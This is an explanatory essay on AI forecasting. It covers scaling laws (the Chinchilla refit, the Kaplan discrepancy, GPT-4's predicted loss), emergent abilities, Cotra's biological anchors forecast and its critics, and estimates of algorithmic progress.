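L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the added loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the added loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

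The constants DeepMind published for its Chinchilla scaling formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts, then refitted the formula. The original fit implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original fit also gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

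Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. DeepMind's paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. More seriously, DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods.

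With these constants, it is possible to work out what ten times more compute buys. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so multiplying both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16, multiplies it by ten. The table starts from Chinchilla and adds Gopher for comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
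| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |

Most of the loss is E, which no model can remove, so ten times the compute lowers the total loss by only 2.7%. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. But the two penalties together fall by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, and each further tenfold increase in compute removes another third of what is left.

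Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in benchmark performance. By the formula, Gopher's loss is only 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's, but Gopher scored almost eight percentage points lower on MMLU.

The formula also explains how developers could follow poor advice for two years without noticing. For a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's scale, Kaplan's split gives a loss of 1.923 instead of 1.921, a difference that would be very hard to detect. The error grows as compute increases further. After a thousandfold increase, an exponent of 0.73 gives a model about five times larger than an exponent of 0.50 does.

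### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so runs that stopped early did not benefit from the lower rate. Two papers in 2024 found that this was not the main cause of the difference.

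*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's experiment on two datasets, then changed one thing at a time. Its starting exponent is higher than Kaplan's 0.73 because Kaplan's team got that figure by adjusting their raw result, 0.88, for the amount of text in each update.

| Change, added to those above unless noted | Model-size exponent on the two datasets | Fit (R², where 1 is perfect) |
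|---|---|---|
| None: Kaplan's method | 0.84 and 0.86 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 and 0.70 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.993 to 0.994 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 and 0.52 | 0.997 to 0.998 |

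The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan's team left this layer out when they counted parameters and computation. Leaving it out makes little difference for a large model, but in the smallest models Porian and colleagues tested, the layer accounted for roughly 90% of the computation.

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team gave every model the same warm-up of 3,000 updates, about 1.6 billion tokens. The ideal training run for a small model was often shorter than that, so small models had to process extra text to complete the warm-up. This made them seem to need more data than they did. As a result, the amount of data needed appeared to grow slowly with compute, and the best model size quickly.

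Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. They started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the embedding parameters and simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range. The simulated exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, although the original formula gives about 0.5. Embeddings account for roughly half of the total in a model with 10 million other parameters, but hardly count in a very large model. Pearce and Song also explained why Kaplan's loss seemed to fall so slowly with compute. His formula has no E, the term for loss that compute can't remove. When they fitted that formula to their simulated data, they got an exponent close to his.

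Kaplan's team had left out the embeddings because the trends looked cleaner without them. Their fits were excellent, but so were those at every other step in Porian's table, so the quality of the fit could not have shown that the advice was wrong for models a hundred times larger. Developers also can't assume that the Chinchilla law holds far beyond the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their own data, which suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than the law predicted. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, the training setup and the fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check them.

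The form of the law also affects how well it extrapolates. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws to models that shared a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted the loss of models with other ratios. The Chinchilla law was more accurate, with an average R² of 0.78 compared with 0.50 for Kaplan's. Developers often need such predictions, because the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers now train them on far more data than the rule recommends, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

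### Predicting GPT-4

GPT-4 was a harder test because OpenAI made its prediction before it knew the result. It trained smaller models by the same methods, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law to their final losses, with a constant for the loss that no model can remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used this law to predict the model's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

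The GPT-4 prediction extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of training compute, an increase that takes almost six years at fivefold growth a year. But it covered a single training run with fixed methods. Over six years, developers also change their data, model designs and training methods, and a scaling law fitted to the old ones may not hold for the new ones. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

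OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability, measured by the share of problems it would solve in a test called HumanEval. This time it extrapolated from models with up to 1/1,000 of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the method works only for problems that small models sometimes solve. OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

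### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that could not be predicted from the smaller models' performance. It called these abilities emergent. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition until they reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

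When a test score doesn't improve as models grow, it can still improve with further scaling. One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested training a similar-sized model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed the test. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then passed it without that design change. More compute had been enough, though nobody could have known this from the smaller models' results.

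If important abilities appear this way, a smooth loss curve says little about when they will arrive. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford answered in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers keep score. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that some metrics turn gradual progress into a sudden leap. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer counts, its score is p⁵:

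| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reports that larger models improved gradually when the Stanford researchers scored addition by how many digits were correct.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. They found that on six tasks, loss improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought the choice of metric was at best a partial explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the model picks one option, so errors can't accumulate over a long answer. Other scientists told Quanta that the Stanford paper does not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

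For forecasting, whether the jump is predictable matters more than whether it is real. The jump in the second column is a real change in how useful the model is, because a person who needs a sum needs every digit to be right. But a forecaster can predict it by measuring p in small models, extrapolating it, and calculating p⁵. To do this, the forecaster must know in advance which smooth quantity underlies the ability. That quantity is obvious for addition, but nobody has identified an equivalent for running a laboratory or a company.

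The scale at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues noted that better data could give smaller models the same ability, so the thresholds they listed depend as much on the training methods of 2022 as on the tasks.

### From loss to task scores

Later research has tried to predict task scores directly, with mixed success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined published data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. It describes a neural network trained to predict these paths from a model's earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks,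 the network's predictions of accuracy were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) left out loss and fitted a power law directly from compute to benchmark accuracy. It used models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much, with an average error below three percentage points. That is encouraging, but if training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 6.7 covers only about 14 months of progress. The fit also excluded results less than five points above chance because they were too noisy. The method therefore needs a model that has already begun to show the ability, and Wei's examples lack one.

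Loss is most informative about a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with equal loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design, as long as they learned from the same mix of text. The relationship between loss and ability differs greatly between tasks, and on some tasks a lower loss does not bring a higher score. Developers also change their mix of data from one generation to the next, so a relationship measured on an old model may not hold for a new one.

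Partly for this reason, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute instead of what they achieve on average. For each benchmark, it fits a curve near the top of the scores observed after any further training by developers. This curve has to move whenever methods improve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities" and notes that performance now depends on compute spent after the initial training as well as during it.

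### A measured link without a threshold

Moravec estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, but he had to assume the link between computing power and ability. Scaling laws replaced part of that assumption with measurements. By 2023 a developer could predict a model's loss across a 10,000-fold increase in compute and some abilities across a 1,000-fold increase, while no hardware forecast had passed a comparable test.

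But no scaling law gives the loss at which AI would transform society, and the forecast date depends heavily on that number. Suppose a transformative model needed its two Chinchilla penalties to add up to 0.05, down from Chinchilla's 0.157. By the corrected formula, this would take about 600 times Chinchilla's compute, or four years of growth at fivefold a year. If the sum had to fall to 0.02, it would take about 100,000 times Chinchilla's compute, or just over seven years. The two targets differ by only 0.03 in loss, which is also the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E. Nobody knows what a model could do at either level, so forecasters still had to get a threshold from another source before they could use a scaling law to estimate a date.

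## 2020 to 2026: The biological anchors forecast and how it fared

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain, the genome and evolution as reference points to estimate the missing threshold, the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model. She used a scaling law to get from the size of a finished system to the compute needed to train it, a step Moravec had lacked.

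The model has four inputs: the training compute a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, the price of computation, and the most that anyone will spend on one training run. As Epoch AI explains, the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress, which gives forecasters something concrete to measure.

### From a speed to a total

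Cotra took the brain's speed from a companion report, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compared four ways of estimating it. One is to count signals between nerve cells. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals a second. At one operation per signal, that is 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which includes Moravec's 10¹⁴. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

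The simplest anchor multiplies this speed by the time a person takes to learn. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, from birth to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's range for the brain gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over 32 years. Carey's 2018 calculation had the same form but used 18 years.

Moravec's threshold was the speed a computer would need to run a finished mind, whereas the lifetime anchor is the total number of operations needed to train one. A machine that matched Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed would need 32 years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a developer who wants to finish training in 90 days needs a machine about 130 times faster.

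Cotra doubted that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* program, had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces or physical objects. Cotra set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, a choice she said she made "somewhat arbitrarily".

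Even then, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. If the lifetime anchor were right, a company could probably have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and several companies had that much money and a strong incentive to spend it. Cotra therefore ruled out training requirements below AlphaStar's compute and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

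### The larger anchors

Most of the weight went to three "neural network" anchors, which assume a model somewhat larger than a brain and trained much as models were in 2020. Comparisons between human technology and its natural counterparts led Cotra to allow ten times the brain's speed, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of the model's experience. Networks of the time did between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per parameter per second at human speed. Taking about 30 gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. Training compute is then:

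**training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points**

The middle term is the "effective horizon length", roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, but judging how well a model runs a company might take years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible.

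Her rule for the number of data points had it grow slightly more slowly than the number of parameters. As a simplification, suppose the model needs one data point per parameter. With a horizon of one second:

10¹⁶ × 1 × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

With a horizon of one hour the total is about 10³⁴, and with one year it is about 10³⁸.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. With an average horizon of five years, the same multiplication gives about 10³³ FLOP. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and engineers might do the same. Cotra herself objected that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by this logic a model that learns new games as flexibly as an animal should have cost only a couple of million dollars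 to train. Nobody had produced one despite various attempts.

The largest anchor is the total computation done by nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm. About 10²¹ worms, each doing 10⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, come to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought this much computation or less would very probably be enough to train transformative AI, since AlphaStar's training run amounted to less than one second of evolution at that rate.

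| Anchor | Central estimate with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | About 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | About 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | About 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months to years | About 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | No estimate | 10% |

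The weights are judgements. In the last case, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### From required compute to a date

A transformative model becomes affordable when:

**dollars spent × FLOP per dollar = FLOP required with 2020 methods / gain from better algorithms**

*Biological Anchors* (2022), by the writer Scott Alexander, gives Cotra's figures for the other three inputs. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and she expected the price to halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a national economy.

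This calculation assumes a compute requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, reported that Cotra gave this amount a 50% chance of being enough. In 2020 it would have cost 10¹⁸ dollars. By 2025 the price of compute and the amount required have each halved twice, so the cost is about $60 quadrillion, or 60 million times the $1 billion budget. After that, the budget grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and the cost falls by a factor of 1.74, so the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 a year and closes in 2045. The budget would then be $1 trillion, well above 1% of US GDP, so Cotra's spending limit pushes the date somewhat later.

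According to Alexander, the full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled the result as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median near 2050. According to Grilo and Holm's *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), the probability for 2036 was 2% on Cotra's conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on her aggressive ones.

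### Whether the brain is a guide

Yudkowsky rejected the method itself. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, but that this is easier to overlook because nobody knows how a brain turns computation into thought.

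Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thought those conditions held for computation. Scaling laws support the first condition, but they don't show whether AI becomes transformative at the brain's total computation, which Yudkowsky disputed.

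Yudkowsky's other main argument was that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. The rate she assumed implied that AI had become only about fifty times more efficient since 2006, so researchers should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with 2006 methods and fifty times the compute. Yudkowsky thought this absurd. He expected AGI to come from an approach that nobody had thought of yet, and to arrive before 2050 because new approaches would tend to learn less like evolution and more like a child.

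Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, replied with a comparison from chess. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern algorithms could have matched it with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have made the same compute more than a thousand times cheaper, so by that measure hardware had contributed more. Christiano added that algorithms contributed more at the level of play reached in 2015, because the old algorithms basically cannot reach it on any amount of hardware. How much compute a better algorithm saves therefore depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison, which later mattered a great deal for Cotra's forecast.

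Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new approach would take over by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method for the more modest purpose of setting rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. In his lay summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI: The Biological Anchors Method in a Nutshell*, he nonetheless calls the biological anchors forecast the one he finds most informative.

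Yudkowsky also cited the writer Charles Platt's quip that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years. Matthew Barnett checked the quip against a set of past predictions and found that it fitted poorly, though the median prediction was 25 years out when he excluded dates after 2100. The quip is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer looks respectable, but it doesn't identify which of Cotra's assumptions was wrong.

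### A few numbers that decide the date

A narrower criticism held up better. *On bio anchors* (nostalgebraist, 2022), one of more than a dozen responses collected in *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022), argued that the report, for all its detail, depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable, even enough to rerun evolution. The post added in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had admitted to spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

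In 2022, Alexander tested how much the forecast depended on its inputs. He reweighted the anchors, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2%, let the price of computation halve every 3.5 years instead of 2.5, and sped up algorithmic progress so that the computation required halved every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The changes partly cancelled, because most delayed the date while faster algorithms brought it forward, and this made the forecast look sturdy. The fastest algorithmic progress he tried was a factor of 1.6 a year, about half of what researchers have since measured.

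In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett objected that the model treated several uncertain quantities as fixed. He argued that giving them proper ranges would make the final distribution much wider, and he doubted that the forecast should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same objection. He had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than her model assumed.

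### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, transformative AI arrives through a steady process in which earlier AI plays no part. By contrast, in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much research goes into them. Investment rises as AI becomes more valuable, and AI systems do a growing share of the research.

The central quantity is the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. Crossing that gap would take nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. He thought growth would be at least fivefold a year once AI could do a fifth of the work, and might reach a hundredfold. He put the probability of crossing the gap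 in less than five years at about 60%, and in less than one year at about 15%.

Counterintuitively, for a fixed difficulty of full automation, a wider gap makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI that can help with research appears earlier. In Davidson's model, shortening the time to cross the gap by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

Accounting for AI speeding up its own development moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He doubts that this explains why the original forecast now looks too late, because the feedback had barely begun when he wrote and even 2043 already seemed late.

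### What the data showed

Cotra predicted hardware prices and spending well. Her assumptions imply that $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, released that July, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ in training. The price of GPU computation also halved about every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021, as she assumed. Using figures John Crox assembled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data, Alexander also found her close on spending and price, although she had not accounted for training runs getting longer.

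Cotra's large error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, which is within the range of estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Each year's models therefore needed a third of the previous year's compute for the same result. Over a decade, efficiency grows 14-fold at 30% a year and 59,000-fold at 200%.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. She assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear benchmarks and that a transformative model might need progress on several skills at once. Alexander attributes most of the remaining error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that measured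 progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Christiano's chess example had suggested the same.

Published comparisons of the forecast with the outcome disagree on both the expected and the actual growth of effective compute. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and that it grew by a factor of 10.7. Crox's 2025 update put the expected factor in Davidson's model at about 2.5 and the actual one at about 12. Both use a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, but Alexander has physical compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year and Crox by a factor of 4 to 5, so their actual rates differ.

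The expected rates are harder to reconcile. Alexander gives 3.6 both for the growth in effective compute that the forecasters expected and for the measured growth in physical compute, so one of these figures may be a mistake. Cotra's assumptions, which have spending rise a thousandfold by 2025, imply a rate well above 3.6 until then and about 2.5 afterwards. Davidson's starting values also imply roughly 2.5. So 2.5 describes long-run growth in both models better than 3.6 does, and using it makes their error larger.

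### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's median requirement was around 10³⁵. Alexander rounds the distance to twelve orders of magnitude. With the formula for years to threshold, the four rates give:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (expected, Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
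| 3.6× (expected, Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× (measured, Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12× (measured, Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3 to 3 times a year, raises combined growth from 2.5 to about 5.8 times a year and brings the forecast date forward to 2036. This accounts for 14 of the 19 years between the table's first and last rows, which supports Alexander's view that this input caused most of the forecast's error.

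The table replaces a wide distribution of requirements with a single number and assumes that growth stays constant for decades. Cotra assumed that spending would grow more slowly after 2025 and eventually reach a ceiling, while Davidson assumed that growth would speed up as AI contributed to the research. The calculation also treats an algorithmic gain as the same multiplier on compute for GPT-3 and for a model a trillion times larger. Yudkowsky had rejected that assumption, and Christiano's chess programs suggest he was at least partly right.

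Physical compute may not keep up either. Crox listed energy, cost and chip production among the bottlenecks that could limit its growth, though he expected most of them to matter only after 2030.

### The dispute over the threshold

Alexander concluded that one wrong parameter had spoiled an otherwise impressive forecast. He wrote that Davidson's model gave AGI in 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox had both raised the growth rates and lowered the compute required, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². The faster growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together, the two changes gave late 2028, or about 2030 when averaged over scenarios that included a slowdown.

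The lower requirement came from looking at AI systems instead of brains. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. He conceded that the 2.5% figure was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. At 10%, with a narrower gap and no slowdown, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026 under his model. That has not happened, with weeks of the year left.

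A critic who sided with Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that the forecast's real failure was its estimate of required compute. In the critic's view, knowing how much compute AGI takes is harder than extrapolating budgets and prices, since anyone can correct a growth rate later. Kokotajlo, who went on to write well-known forecasts of his own, kept Cotra's framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates. The critic granted that rough guesses often combine well. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But this works only when each guess is roughly right. The critic argued that averaging six anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind them has little to do with AGI, and cited as a sign of this an anchor based almost entirely on nematodes.

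Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. If a forecaster keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, the date barely changes. This shows that the extreme anchors, including the one based on nematodes, had little effect on the forecast, but it leaves open whether a brain-sized model is the right reference. Checking the forecast against growth rates can't settle that question, because the true compute requirement will be known only once someone has built transformative AI.

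An anchor can still be ruled out as too low if effective compute reaches it and transformative AI has not arrived. The next table starts from GPT-3 in May 2020 and shows when effective compute reaches each anchor, at the growth rate projected in the models and at the rate Alexander reports.

| Anchor (FLOP with 2020 methods) | At 2.5× a year | At 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, 10²⁷ | 2029 | 2023 |
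| Short horizon, 10³¹ | 2039 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon, 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 2046 to 2049 | 2030 to 2031 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁸ | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2064 | 2037 |

The choice of anchor moves the forecast date by up to 14 years at the faster rate and up to 35 at the slower one. The lifetime anchor has failed as a central estimate, since AI passed it around the end of 2023 without having an impact as large as the industrial revolution's.

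Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out as well, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs for each lesson in training, which may be much shorter than the tasks it can do afterwards. Current models learned largely by predicting the next token, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day. If anything, this supports Cotra's suggestion that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones, which would put the compute requirement nearer 10³¹ than 10³⁵. If growth continues at 10.7 times a year, the leading models will reach 10³¹ in the second half of 2027.

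## 2013 to 2026: Measuring progress in algorithms

Analysts can estimate training compute from the chips used and the training time. The other part of effective compute, the gain from better algorithms, is harder to measure because researchers have to work out how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. Developers rarely spend millions of dollars training a large model with outdated methods to find out.

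### Compute-equivalent gain

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which compute would have to rise to bring the same benefit with the old one. Suppose the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

10²¹ / (2.5 × 10²⁰) = 4

If a new method has a gain of 4, a developer who uses 10²¹ FLOP with it has an effective compute of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a second improvement has a gain of 3, forecasters usually assume a combined gain of 12.

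This arithmetic works only if a method's gain is the same at every scale and doesn't depend on which other improvements the developer uses. The old method must also be able to reach the target at all, which the 1995 algorithms in Christiano's chess comparison could not.

### Fixed targets

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early attempt to compare how much algorithms and hardware had contributed to progress. It covered satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. The data were noisy, but better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small, fairly steady improvements. By that measure, a forecaster who looked only at hardware missed between a third and a half of the progress.

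Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study, which Cotra relied on, applied the idea to neural networks. By 2019 the most efficient image classifiers needed 44 times less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet had in 2012. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost of a given computation would have fallen about 11-fold over the same period.

The choice of target affects the result. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved, for several levels of accuracy. They measured accuracy by how often a network's first guess is right, which is about 63% of the time for AlexNet and about 87% for the best networks of 2021 without additional training data.

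| Target accuracy | Months for the compute requirement to halve | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | About 250,000× |

The last figure is not credible, presumably because it depends on a few very recent networks. But the rate rises steadily even without it. Measuring progress against a target that the field passed years ago, such as AlexNet's accuracy, therefore understates how fast the best algorithms are improving.

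### A statistical estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and training tokens become more productive every year:

**loss = E + A / (p × N)ᵅ + B / (q × D)ᵝ**

Here p and q grow at constant exponential rates. If q doubles, one trillion tokens are as useful as two trillion were before. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, or about 22,000-fold in a little under ten years.

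The researchers could not separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms, so the gain includes both. They also warned that developers may have adopted more favourable ways of evaluating their models over time, which would look like progress.

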